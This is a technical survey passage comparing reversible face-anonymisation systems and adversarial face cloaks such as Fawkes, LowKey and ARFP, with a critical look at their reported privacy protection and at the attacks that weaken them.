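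The network works on pictures 128 pixels square. The software appends 16 values to the three colour values of each pixel. These represent the bits of the password, with −0.5 for 0 and +0.5 for 1, and are the same at every pixel. To restore the face, the user runs the same network with these 16 values negated, which is equivalent to flipping every bit of the password. In a four-bit version, 0100 would undo 1011.

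Using one network for both jobs saves memory on a camera. The coupling layers in an invertible network guarantee that its changes can be reversed, but this network has to learn to reverse the change when given the flipped password, along with everything else in the table.

| Training term | Weight | What it penalises | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password prediction | 1 | A helper network's errors in working out the password from the original and the protected face | The network ignoring the password |
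| Dissimilarity | 2 | Similar embeddings for faces made with different passwords | Passwords that change only colour and texture |
| Hidden identity | 2 | A recogniser naming the person in a protected or wrongly restored face | A stranger who still matches the original person |
| Pixel restoration | 100 | Pixel differences between the original and the correctly restored face | Poor copies |
| Restored identity | 1 | A recogniser failing to name the correctly restored face | Blurry copies that lose the person's features |
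| Background | 10 | Pixel differences between the original and a protected or wrongly restored picture | Changes outside the face |
| Realism | 1 | A second helper network telling generated faces from real ones | Outputs that don't look like faces |

The dissimilarity term for two faces with embeddings e₁ and e₂ is

max(0, cos(e₁, e₂))

The loss falls to zero once the embeddings are at right angles, so making the faces more different doesn't reduce it further. The software applies it to two protected faces, to two wrongly restored faces, and to a protected face paired with a wrongly restored one. The last pairing matters because an attacker who typed a wrong password and got the same face back would know the guess had failed.

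Gu and colleagues had to train their network to be sensitive to the password. When they left wrong passwords out of the training, the network failed to hide people's identities from someone who entered a wrong password.

The recogniser in the hidden-identity term also trains throughout, learning to identify people from their protected faces while the transformer learns to prevent this. Gu, Luo and colleagues write in their *Supplementary Material* that this should give some resistance to an attacker who retrains a recogniser. When they froze the recogniser, the transformer gave everyone the same obviously fake face.

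### Why a plausible wrong answer helps the owner

A 16-bit password has only 65,536 possible values. The network takes 0.0266 seconds to process 12 faces on one graphics card, so an attacker with a copy of the network could try every password on a picture in about two and a half minutes. Ordinary encryption with such a short key would be easy to break, because every wrong key would produce gibberish. With this network, every password produces a face, so the attacker has no obvious way to tell which one is real.

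In theory, the attacker could never tell which face was the original. Suppose the network worked perfectly, and the attacker applied some password *q* to a protected face and got Zoe. Applying the flipped version of *q* to Zoe would give back the same protected face, so Zoe could have been the original. The same is true of every other face on the list. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their network "cannot achieve this theoretical robustness", because generated faces contain flaws that an attacker could learn to detect.

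These flaws were visible to people in the paper's own tests. Shown a real face beside a generated one, people picked the protected face as more realistic 28.9% of the time and the wrongly restored face 15.4% of the time. Perfect fakes would score 50%. The test also left out pictures in which a man's face had hair that obviously belonged to a woman. Such pictures would help an attacker because they are easy to rule out. In a version with 8-bit passwords, half the passwords produced women and half produced men, whatever the sex of the original person.

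An attacker who suspects a particular person can do better by comparing all 65,536 faces with a named photograph of that person. A face matcher that wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand would accept about 65 of the faces by chance, so the attacker would need a stricter threshold. A well-restored face should pass that too. Gu and colleagues claim protection only against attackers who have no other identifying information, which excludes a platform that holds the family's labelled albums.

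People usually judged that the protected face and the original showed different people. Gu and colleagues showed each pair of pictures to three people, asked whether both showed the same person, and took the majority answer. That answer was yes for 4.7% of pairs that matched an original with its protected face, 100% with the correctly restored face, and 0.7% with a wrongly restored face. The 4.7% was seven of 150 pairs, mostly difficult pictures such as side views and dimly lit faces.

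### RiDDLE: encrypting a generator's code

More realistic replacement faces would give the attacker fewer clues. *RiDDLE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) generates them with StyleGAN2, a network already trained to draw convincing faces from lists of numbers called latent codes. An encoder estimates the latent code for a photograph. A small network, the encryptor, then mixes this code with a password, itself a randomly chosen latent code, and StyleGAN2 draws a face from the resulting encrypted code. To restore the original, the software runs the encrypted code through the same encryptor with the same password.

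Only the encryptor needs training, and its loss terms are much like those of Gu and colleagues. It can be trained on random codes instead of photographs, but this lowers picture quality.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs of public figures, recognisers identified 1.6% to 3.2% of RiDDLE's protected faces and at least 99.6% of the correctly restored ones. For the face identity transformer, Li, Wang and colleagues measured 4.2% to 7.2% for protected faces and at least 96.7% for correctly restored ones. With a wrong password, RiDDLE's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.028 to the original, compared with 0.058 for the protected face, so a wrong guess gave the attacker a face no more similar to the original than the protected one.

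Restoration works less well when the owner has only the protected picture, because the encoder must then estimate the encrypted code from it, and the estimate is not exact. In a later comparison on LFW, faces that RiDDLE restored from the picture had a PSNR of 21.65 dB, an error of about 21 grey levels, while faces it restored from the stored code had a PSNR of 27.14 dB. To get the better result, the owner has to keep the code, a file of numbers, for every face.

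Even then, StyleGAN2 generates the restored face as a new image. Li, Wang and colleagues compare the process to super-resolution, because the restored faces are sharper than the originals. Some of their detail was never in the original photograph, which may bother a family more than a slight blur would.

### PRO-Face S: hiding the original behind a blur or a borrowed face

The later comparison comes from *PRO-Face S* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which lets the owner choose the disguise. Ordinary software first makes a copy of the face and blurs it, pixelates it, covers it with a cartoon sticker or swaps in someone else's face. An invertible network then combines the original and the obscured copy into a picture that looks like the copy but has the original hidden in it. People without the password see the disguise.

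PRO-Face S replaces the discarded second output with a pattern computed from the password, instead of the random numbers HiNet uses, and also feeds this pattern into every layer of the network. It makes the pattern with PBKDF2, a standard function for turning passwords into keys, so changing one bit of the password changes the whole pattern.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions. Given a wrong password, one returns something like random noise, and the other returns the obscured picture again, to suggest that it is an ordinary blurred photograph with nothing to recover. Both lack the advantage of the face identity transformer, because an attacker who gets a clear face knows that the guess was right. The password therefore has to be hard to guess. The prototype runs only 10 rounds of PBKDF2, for demonstration, and a real system would need far more to slow an attacker.

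The owner gets back a much better copy. On LFW, restored faces reached 46.87 dB in the noise version, an error of about one grey level, and 37.95 dB in the other, compared with 30.8 dB for the face identity transformer in the same test. However, the pictures were only 112 pixels square, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether restoration survives JPEG compression. It probably doesn't, because the protected picture differs from the obscured copy by only one or two grey levels on average, and the hidden photograph has to fit within that difference.

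Yuan and colleagues measured how closely pictures resembled each other but did not test whether recognisers could match the faces. They assume that the obscured copy is already private, which they admit isn't always true. They tested pixelation at about 12 squares across a face, only slightly coarser than the mosaics in which McPherson and colleagues' retrained recogniser identified most of the celebrities. Swapping faces avoids this problem but creates another, because the replacement faces in these tests belonged to real celebrities.

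### G2Face: the recovery data travels with the picture

*G2Face* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small network to generate a new identity from random numbers instead of borrowing a real person's. It also fits a three-dimensional model to the original face so that the replacement has the same pose, expression and face shape.

G2Face hides the original person's embedding, 512 numbers of 32 bits each (16,384 bits in all), in the protected picture. To restore the face, a second network extracts the embedding, with about one or two wrong bits per picture, and the generator redraws the person from it. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits, the restored faces had a PSNR of 22.8 dB and an average cosine similarity of 0.795 to the originals.

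The user doesn't need a password, which Yang and colleagues present as a convenience, but this also means that anyone with the software can restore the face. An attacker may not need to restore it, because they can read out the hidden embedding and compare it directly with the embeddings of named photographs.

### Flipping the signs of noise

*Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) reintroduces a key and requires no training. The method starts from a public diffusion model for faces. Such models often add randomness as they remove noise, but DDIM makes every step deterministic, so the software can also run the steps in reverse. This turns a photograph into the particular noise from which the model would generate it.

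This noise consists of 12,288 numbers that follow a bell curve centred on zero. The curve is symmetrical, so changing the sign of any of them gives equally typical noise, from which the model should draw an equally realistic face. A 128-bit key determines which signs to flip. If three of the numbers are 0.8, −1.3 and 0.2, and the key flips the first and third, they become −0.8, −1.3 and −0.2. Flipping the same two again restores them.

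The software flips signs only in the face region and copies everything else from the original at each step. To restore the face, it converts the protected picture to noise, flips the same signs back, and runs the model again.

Recovery is approximate, despite the phrase "exact identity recovery" in the abstract. DDIM is exactly reversible only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and the software uses 50 steps. The model's image compression also loses some detail. In the tests, the two stronger recognisers failed to match about 30% of restored faces to their owners, compared with fewer than 1% of unprotected faces.

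### Face matching before and after

Labarbarie and colleagues also compared their method with three others on 1,600 pairs of LFW photographs, each pair showing one person. They protected the second photograph in each pair and tried to match it to the first. The third of these, *iFADIT* (2025), separates a code for identity from a code for everything else and uses a key to transform only the identity code.

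The table gives the percentage of faces that still matched at a threshold allowing at most one false match per thousand comparisons. Each range covers three recognisers, which matched between 91.0% and 99.6% of the faces before protection.

| System | Protected | Restored with the right key | With a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiDDLE, from the picture alone | 0.3–0.6 | 0.3–0.8 | Identity not recovered |
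| RiDDLE, with the stored code | 0.3–0.6 | 21.0–33.9 | Identity not recovered |
| G2Face | 0.1–1.1 | 24.8–79.9 | Identity leaks |
| iFADIT | 1.2–1.7 | 0.3–1.0 | Identity not recovered |
| Keyed diffusion | 0.3–0.6 | 38.8–70.5 | Identity not recovered |

All four systems hide faces well from these recognisers. Even at 1.7%, only about 12 of 700 portraits would match. But none of the recognisers had trained on protected faces.

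They differ on restoration. Li, Wang and colleagues reported 99.6% for RiDDLE, but that figure fell to a third at best, and to almost nothing without the stored code. Li and Wang's team may have compared each restored face with the photograph it came from, which is easier than matching a different picture of the same person. *iFADIT* acknowledges that its generator cannot reproduce the original exactly, and that its second code still carries some identity.

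The last column means little for iFADIT, or for RiDDLE without its stored code, because the right key failed too. Labarbarie and colleagues tested the other systems with a random key and with a key that had one wrong bit, and only G2Face still revealed who the person was. This isn't surprising, because G2Face's recovery data doesn't depend on a secret chosen by the user.

With a wrong key, the diffusion method sometimes returns a different face and sometimes a badly corrupted picture. An attacker who gets a corrupted picture can tell that the key was wrong, although Labarbarie and colleagues say that the method prevents this. This weakness hardly matters with a random 128-bit key, because nobody could try every key. Plausible wrong faces are most useful when people choose their own passwords, which are much easier to guess.

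### SIDeR: a decoy that machines still recognise

*SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) hides both the original photograph and a decoy face inside a cover face. A diffusion model generates the cover and the decoy, both new faces. One invertible network uses the key to hide the original in the cover, and a second hides the decoy in the result. Without the right key, the software opens only the outer layer and returns the decoy, so a snooper may believe they have unlocked the picture. With the right key, it opens both layers and restores the original at about 39 to 40 dB, an error of less than three grey levels.

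SIDeR hides a person's identity from human viewers but is meant to leave the person recognisable to machines. Its intended uses include online banking, where a face matcher still has to verify the customer. Bao and colleagues therefore adjust both new faces, the protected one and the decoy, until recognisers match them to the original person. On average over four recognisers and two portrait collections, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, the protected pictures matched 97.4% of the time and the recovered decoys 97.3%. The thresholds allowed one false match in a hundred, and ranged from a cosine similarity of 0.167 to 0.409 depending on the recogniser.

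SIDeR does the opposite of what a parent needs to stop a platform from recognising their children. Relatives would see strangers, while the platform could still group the pictures under the right names. The decoy also would not fool a snooper who ran it through a face matcher.

The decoy also depends on the attacker using the software as supplied. The program stops at the outer layer when the key is wrong or missing, so someone who had extracted both networks could open the outer layer and then try keys on the inner one directly.

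### Attackers who don't use the key

A wrong-key test only shows how the designers' own deobfuscator responds to a wrong password. A restoration attacker can train another deobfuscator that needs no password, using public photographs protected under thousands of random passwords.

Gu and colleagues trained networks to restore the original faces from six earlier methods of hiding them, one network per method. One of the six was a learned anonymiser by Ren and colleagues that was never meant to be reversible. The network trained on it restored faces with an average pixel error of 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the face identity transformer using the right password. So a learned anonymiser can leave much of the original in the picture even when it isn't designed to. Gu and colleagues give no result for a network trained to restore faces protected by their own method without the password.

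An attacker could train a new recogniser on the finished system for as long as they liked. The closest the experiments came to this was a recogniser trained alongside the transformer, but its learning rate was a tenth of the other networks' to preserve what it had already learned.

The later designs have the same gap. Yuan and colleagues tried wrong passwords and tried restoring from the obscured copy instead of the protected picture. They describe their analysis as empirical and do not claim the rigorous security of cryptography. Labarbarie and colleagues tested only keys. *A Key-Driven Framework for Identity-Preserving Face Anonymization* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2024) presents a related system in which a server uses the key to confirm who is in a protected picture without restoring it. It covers attackers who guess the key or gain access to that server.

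A trained attack is worth trying. If the picture and a 16-bit password are enough to restore a face, the picture must contain all the information needed except the two bytes of the password. An encrypted file also contains everything but its key, but cryptographers have searched for shortcuts through the standard ciphers for decades without success. A network trained to produce wrong results for wrong passwords has had no comparable scrutiny.

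The diffusion method may also give attackers a shortcut, because it hides only the signs of the noise values. Anyone can use the public model to convert a protected face back to noise and read the values' approximate sizes. P3 also hid the signs of its largest coefficients, but McPherson and colleagues' network still recognised faces. The sizes of the noise values may reveal much less about a person than P3's coefficients did, but finding out would require retraining a recogniser.

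If the parent protects a whole album with one password, a single public original can also put the other pictures at risk. With the face identity transformer, an attacker can train a copy of the helper network from the first table to work out the password from the original and its protected version. With the diffusion method, they can convert both pictures to noise and see which signs differ. Either way, they could then restore much of the rest of the album. Deriving a separate key for each picture from one master secret, as k-RTIO does, would stop one public original from exposing the others.

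## Face cloaks, from Fawkes to the keyed restoration of ARFP

A *cloak* is an adversarial perturbation that the owner adds to a face photograph before publishing it, so that people still recognise the person but face-matching software does not. By contrast, when a password system replaces a child's face, relatives without the password see a stranger. Fawkes, the best-known cloaking tool, had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

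Anyone can still recognize the face in a photograph cloaked with Fawkes or its rival LowKey, but neither tool can restore the original. ARFP (May 2026) also keeps the face recognizable, and it adds a key for removing the cloak.

### How Fawkes and LowKey move an embedding

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is meant to protect people from companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web. Such a company compares each new picture, perhaps a frame from a street camera, with a gallery of named photographs. A person in the gallery, say Alice, can't alter the camera's picture, but she can alter her photographs before the company collects them. If the altered photographs have the wrong embeddings, the embedding of a new picture of Alice will be closer to those of somebody else's photographs.

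Fawkes takes a photograph x_T of a person who looks very different from Alice, and searches for the change δ to her photograph *x* that minimises

distance(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), while the visible size of δ stays below a limit ρ

Φ is the network that turns a face into an embedding. The cloaked photograph still looks like Alice, but its embedding lies near the other person's. Each photograph gets its own cloak, so the cloaks are harder to average out than UEP's shared perturbation.

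Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, and every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. They assumed that the company running the recognition has no direct access to the user's photographs. A scraper fits this assumption, but a platform that hosts the photographs, such as Google Photos, does not, and it may already hold years of uncloaked pictures.

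*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) pushes the cloaked picture's embedding as far as it can from the original's, rather than towards another person's, with a penalty for visible change. It does this for four networks at once, both with and without blurring the cloaked picture. Including the blur favours smooth changes that survive if the recogniser's owner tries to filter the cloak out. The calculation also includes the steps in which a real system finds, straightens and crops the face.

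Cherepanova and colleagues used both tools to cloak the gallery photographs of 100 celebrities and tested the results on commercial services. The table gives the percentage of new, uncloaked photographs that each service matched to the right person. In the "Top 50" results, a match counts as correct if the person is among the 50 closest matches, which would be enough for a police force to draw up a list of suspects.

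| Service and measure | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

Fawkes offered little protection. Cherepanova and colleagues note that Shan's team had tested it against commercial services with a gallery of only 50 pictures. Its changes were not very subtle either, although Shan and colleagues called them imperceptible. For its high-protection mode, Zhang and colleagues later measured a PSNR of 22.4 dB, an error of about 19 grey levels.

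### A published photograph cannot change

LowKey's near-perfect scores apply to the services of early 2021. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such scores give false comfort, because nobody can improve a cloak after someone has scraped the photograph. The company can keep the file and try every new recogniser on it for as long as the user's face stays recognisable, so the cloak fails if even one of them works.

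They tested this on FaceScrub's 530 celebrities. In each test, they cloaked all of one person's gallery photographs and checked whether the recogniser could name that person in uncloaked pictures. They repeated each test with 20 people.

A company that knows about the cloak can retrain its recogniser. The cloaking tools are public, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of 265 people and trained a recogniser to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions the same name. They then tested it on cloaks worn by other people. The original recogniser had misidentified cloaked users 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. After retraining, it misidentified cloaked users no more often than unprotected ones.

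Someone training a recogniser could also defeat cloaks simply by waiting for a newer model. The July 2020 version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only the recogniser it had targeted. An April 2021 update completely defeated its new target and also worked against several older networks, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. That recogniser made errors on 16% of pictures with LowKey and about 8% without it.

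Users could not restore their protection by updating Fawkes. When half of a person's photographs carried the old cloak and half the new one, the error rate was only 6% on the network that the new cloak alone had fooled every time. The recogniser looks for the closest match in the gallery, so a few ineffective cloaks are enough for it to identify the person. For the same reason, a single uncloaked photograph greatly reduced the protection. A company could find uncloaked photographs automatically, since a simple classifier told cloaked from uncloaked pictures with 99.8% accuracy.

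Perturbations against ordinary object recognition lose their effect in the same way, over a longer period. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed ImageNet pictures to fool four networks that were current in 2015, and none of the four had the right label among its top five guesses for any of the pictures. A network from December 2015 had the right label in its top five for 36% of them. A vision transformer from October 2020, which nobody had designed to resist this perturbation, had it for 86%, compared with 97% for unperturbed pictures.

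These tests used curated, ready-cropped faces and only one cloaked user at a time, which may have made the recogniser's job easier. The argument about timing doesn't depend on those details, because it concerns whether the user or the recogniser's operator can adapt last. Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the paper, told the Chicago Maroon that someone who knows about a camera at an airport can arrive each year with a better mask. A family album is different because the platform keeps the files and can run next year's recogniser on them even if today's fails.

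### The cloak makers' reply

Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan, who led the Fawkes project, agreed that a new recogniser would always overcome their latest cloak, but told the Chicago Maroon that imperfect tools were still worthwhile: "We're increasing the costs for an attacker." Wenger also complained that media coverage had inflated people's expectations. The University of Chicago Department of Computer Science had itself called Fawkes "a powerful new protection mechanism" in its announcement, *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*.

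In *SoK* (2021), a survey of anti-recognition tools, Wenger, Shan and their co-authors concede that no tool offers strong protection against recognisers that keep improving, because a face changes slowly and an attacker can try again as often as they like and needs only one uncloaked picture. They suggest looking for cloaks with provable guarantees, or having platforms cloak everyone's photographs, including those that friends upload. Cloaking by platforms could help against scrapers, but only if users trust the platform with the originals.

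Cloaks do create some extra work for companies that run face recognisers. Early in 2021 the Fawkes team reported evidence that Microsoft's service had trained against their cloaks, and they updated the tool in response, according to BGR. But the retraining seems to take little work. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues retrained their recogniser in 500 steps of 32 pictures each, which is trivial for a company that already trains face matchers. The Fawkes team last updated the tool in May 2022, so a user who downloads it today gets a cloak that developers of recognisers have had more than four years to overcome.

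### Cropping and purification

Newer cloaks also report high protection rates, but many of the tests overstate the protection. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined how the developers of thirteen methods tested them. Most developers shrank the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size or cropped it roughly around the face. Real systems locate the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and scale the face to a standard position, and then crop it. This resamples the pixels, which weakens a perturbation tuned to a different pixel grid.

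Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same protected files through a realistic pipeline. The share of faces protected by one standard perturbation fell by 30.5 percentage points from 54.8%, while the share protected by their own stronger method fell by only 6.9 points from 92.9%. The losses were much larger on three newer recognisers that neither method had used in its calculations. There, the standard perturbation lost 90 to 98% of its measured protection and the stronger method lost 20 to 69%. Computing the perturbation through the alignment step recovered much of the loss. LowKey had already done this in 2021, but later designers dropped it.

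An attacker can also try *purification*, which means removing the perturbation with a generative or denoising model before recognising the picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like to remove the noise and fill in ordinary detail. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases what the picture showed.

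DiffPure needs no key, and the attacker doesn't have to know which cloak the owner used, but it is slow and handles colour changes badly. Cloaks made by diffusion models can also be weakened in this way before any attack. According to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025), the generator's own denoising works against the perturbation, and an earlier method, DiffProtect, gave limited protection because it didn't account for this.

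### RMT-GAN: a removable cloak without a key

If an attacker can learn to remove a cloak, its designer might want to control who does so. *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes RMT-GAN, which applies a cloak of make-up and can also remove it. A generator copies the make-up from a reference portrait while moving the embedding towards the person in that portrait, and a recovery network learns to undo both changes. The software picks the reference from the 20% of available portraits whose facial proportions are closest to the user's, which makes the result look more natural.

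People can still recognise the face, though it now appears with someone else's make-up. On CelebA-HQ portraits, protected pictures had a PSNR of 21.2 dB. Recognisers matched them to the person in the reference portrait 66.9% of the time on average, with rates from 31.0% to 93.4% depending on the recogniser. They may also have matched the pictures to the real person, since a picture can resemble two people closely enough to match both.

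The recovery test has the same gap. Restored pictures matched the false identity about as rarely as the untouched originals did. Liu, Ma and colleagues conclude that authorised systems can recognise the restored faces, but they don't report how often those faces matched the right person. The recovery network also needs no key, so anyone with a copy of it can remove the make-up.

### Alice, Bob and Eve

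ARFP adds a key and trains against a network that tries to remove the cloak without it. Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three networks in the same arrangement ten years earlier, in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, which Zhang and colleagues don't cite. A network called Alice combines a message with a key and outputs a coded version. Bob receives the coded version and the key, while Eve receives only the coded version, and both try to reconstruct the message. The networks learn the code during training.

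Training alternates between the two sides. Eve trains to make fewer errors. Alice and Bob train together to reduce

Bob's error + (N/2 − Eve's error)² / (N/2)²

where N is the number of bits in the message, and Eve's error is the number she gets wrong. The second part is zero when Eve gets exactly half the bits wrong, as she would by guessing. Abadi and Andersen deliberately did not try to make her error as large as possible. If Eve got every bit wrong, she could flip all her answers and get every bit right.

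They also didn't trust the Eve from training to test the finished code, so they fixed Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch. With 16-bit messages, 14 of 20 runs had met the targets, which required Eve to get at least 7.3 bits wrong. Against these 14, the best of the new Eves got 6.1 bits wrong on average and 4.67 in the worst case for Alice and Bob, so the codes were less safe than they had seemed against the original Eve. In a version with public keys, new Eves usually read the messages almost as well as Bob.

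### The networks in ARFP

Zhang and colleagues built ARFP (Asymmetric Reversible Face Protection) on Chameleon, a 2024 method in which a network generates a personal cloak for each user. ARFP's obfuscator G corresponds to Alice, its authorised restorer R to Bob, and its restoration attacker A to Eve.

G receives a face *x*, a secret 256-bit key *k* and a *nonce* *m*, which is a 64-bit number meant to reveal tampering. It produces

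z = x + α · Δ(x, k, m)

where Δ is the perturbation and α, set to 0.05, controls its strength. A small network converts the key and nonce into pairs of numbers, γ and β, for the layers of G. These scale and shift the layer's intermediate results:

new value = γ · old value + β

Suppose one value inside G measures an edge along the cheek and equals 0.6. One key might give γ = 1.5 and β = −0.2, which turns the value into 0.7. Another might give γ = −0.5 and β = 0.1, which turns it into −0.2. The same edge then leads to a different perturbation under each key, so an attacker can't learn a single rule for removing the perturbation.

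The min-max objective is

min over G and R, max over A, of the average of ‖x − R(z, k, m)‖₁ − λ_rev · L_REV(x, A(z))

The average runs over photographs, keys and nonces. The first term adds up the pixel differences between the original and the authorised restoration, and G and R are trained to make it small. L_REV adds up the attacker's pixel differences in the same way, then adds a weighted sum of their squares, which penalises large errors more heavily. L_REV has a minus sign, so A maximises the whole expression by reducing its own error, while G is trained to increase that error.

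This formula leaves out recognition. The loss that G and R actually train on has four terms:

L_total = λ_rec · L_rec + λ_id · L_id + λ_MSE · L_MSE − λ_rev · L_REV

- L_rec is the error of the authorised restoration, the first term above. Its weight is 10.
- L_id, with a weight of 5, is high when a recogniser gives the protected face and the original similar embeddings.
- L_MSE is the error of a small decoder network D in reading the nonce back from the protected image. Zhang and colleagues don't give its weight.
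- L_REV, the attacker's error, has a weight of 1.

### One training cycle

1. G cloaks a batch of photographs, using keys and nonces.
2. The software keeps G, R and D fixed. A tries to rebuild each original from the protected image alone, and the software adjusts A to reduce L_REV.
3. The software now keeps A fixed. R restores the photographs with the key and nonce, D reads the nonces, a recogniser computes the embeddings, and A tries again to rebuild the originals.
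4. The software adds up the four terms and adjusts G, R and D to lower the total. In the next cycle, A has to learn to undo a slightly different cloak.

The weights decide which changes survive step 4. Suppose a change to G raises the attacker's average pixel error from 0.05 to 0.09, which lowers the total by 0.04. If the authorised error rises from 0.030 to 0.033, its weight of 10 raises the total by 0.03, so the change is worthwhile. If the authorised error rises to 0.035 instead, the total goes up by 0.01, and training moves G the other way. (This ignores the other terms and the squared part of L_REV.)

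ARFP subtracts the attacker's error, so the larger that error gets, the more G is rewarded. Abadi and Andersen avoided this. G could score well by getting the current A to produce something like a photographic negative, which a new attacker would easily learn to invert. Zhang and colleagues did train a separate restoration network for their tests, so their results don't rely on the attacker from training. Abadi and Andersen repeated this kind of test with several new attackers, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so.

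### Protection before and after attacks

ARFP's average protection success rate against eight recognisers was 95.91%, measured on photographs of ten people. The individual percentages are consistent with 10 to 16 test photographs per person, or about 130 in all. The same recognisers would miss about 9% of uncloaked photographs, judging by the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list, so ARFP makes a large difference on this small sample. Cloaking a face takes about 0.05 seconds.

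Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the cloaks with three methods. DiffPure is the general purifier described above. CycleGAN is trained to translate between two collections of pictures, here protected and ordinary faces, without matched pairs. BINN, an invertible network, is trained on matched pairs of original and protected images. The table shows the percentage protection success rate after each attack.

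| Cloak | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1 | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| Chameleon | 70.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| ARFP | 93.4 | 86.5 | 91.2 |

ARFP holds up far better than the others. Zhang and colleagues highlight that 91.2% of its faces stayed unidentifiable after BINN, which they call "the strongest paired attack in this evaluation", though it is the only paired attack in the table. BINN did the most damage to Fawkes and Chameleon, but CycleGAN did the most to ARFP, leaving 13.5% of faces identifiable compared with 8.8% after BINN. The attacker in ARFP's training also learned from pairs, so ARFP may have learned to resist that kind of attacker in particular, which would leave it more vulnerable to other kinds.

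Removing parts of ARFP shows what the training against an attacker and the key each contribute. "Attacked" means after BINN.

| Version | Protection | Protection, attacked | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.9 | 91.2 | 0.94 |
| No attacker in training | 93.8 | 24.5 | 0.98 |
| No key | 94.1 | 41.2 | 0.85 |
| No nonce | 96.5 | 88.4 | 0.94 |

All four versions protect about equally well before an attack. Under attack, protection falls to 24.5% for the version trained without an attacker, about the same as Chameleon's 22.0%. This drop is the best evidence for the three-network design, and a reason to be wary of cloaks whose designers report only protection before an attack. Training against an attacker seems to make cloaked photos less similar to the originals, since SSIM falls from 0.98 to 0.94. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with CycleGAN, the attack that most reduces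 the complete system's protection.

### What does restoration gain?

Zhang and colleagues report a PSNR of 31.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.94 for both protected images and authorised restorations. At face value, restoring an image with the right key brings it no closer to the original than leaving it protected.

The PSNR reported for protected images is probably right, because it fits the results at other perturbation strengths. PSNR was above 35 dB for α below 0.03, and raising α from 0.03 to 0.05 should lower it by about 4.4 dB, to roughly 31 dB. So either the figure for restored images is wrong, or restoration doesn't bring the pixels closer to the original.

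Restoration might still help a family's own photo software recognise the faces, even if people saw no difference. Zhang and colleagues list this as a goal, but they don't report how often recognisers matched restored faces to the right person. For viewing or printing, the parent would do better to keep the original.

The wrong-key results are weak evidence of privacy. With one wrong bit out of 256, R's output falls to 14.3 dB and an SSIM of 0.38, an error of about 49 grey levels. But a stranger who gets this ruined picture can go back to the protected image, which was already readable. The key does prevent a stranger from using R to remove the cloak. The tests of DiffPure, CycleGAN and BINN are better evidence of whether a stranger could remove it some other way.

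The pattern of failure might help an attacker who has a copy of R. The output is at 12.8 dB with 16 wrong bits and 12.1 dB with about 128, as in a random guess, so it improves slightly as the key gets closer. In a good cipher, one wrong bit does as much damage as 128. The attacker can measure the improvement without the original, because the correct restoration should closely resemble the protected image, and could then try to adjust the key step by step. The improvement may be too small for this to work, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it.

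R also needs the nonce. D misreads about one of the nonce's 64 bits (1.2%) from an untouched file and about three (4.5%) after JPEG compression. If a wrong nonce bit does as much harm as a wrong key bit, the owner can't rely on reading the nonce from the picture and must store it for each photograph. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well R restores photographs after JPEG compression.

### The information-theoretic argument

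Zhang and colleagues support ARFP with a proposition about an attacker who estimates the original face's embedding *h* from the protected image *z*. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of *h* over all the faces that could have produced *z*. The less information *z* carries about *h*, the more these faces differ, and the larger the remaining error tends to be.

This would be equally true of blurring or any other alteration, so it doesn't show that ARFP removes much information. Zhang and colleagues say that it implies no guarantee of security. Plenty of information probably remains, because people can still recognise the person in the protected image, and a recogniser that relied on the same features could too.

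### Attackers that ARFP has not faced

The most worrying omission is an attacker who holds original photos and copies of them protected with the victim's own key. A parent might have posted pictures years ago and cloaked them later, or a relative might have shared the originals. Zhang and colleagues trained their paired attacker on pairs "generated from the underlying dataset", without saying which keys those pairs used.

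When Zhang and colleagues tested ARFP without a key, protection under attack fell to 41.2%. They explain that the cloak then becomes a fixed transformation, which an attacker can more easily learn from pairs. ARFP under a single user's key is also close to a fixed transformation, apart from the changing nonce, so protection might fall towards 41% rather than stay at 91% if an attacker has enough pairs made under that key. A handful of pairs may be too few to train a network from scratch, but the attacker could first train on public photographs cloaked under many keys and then adapt the network to the victim's key. Abadi and Andersen avoided this problem by assuming a new key for every message.

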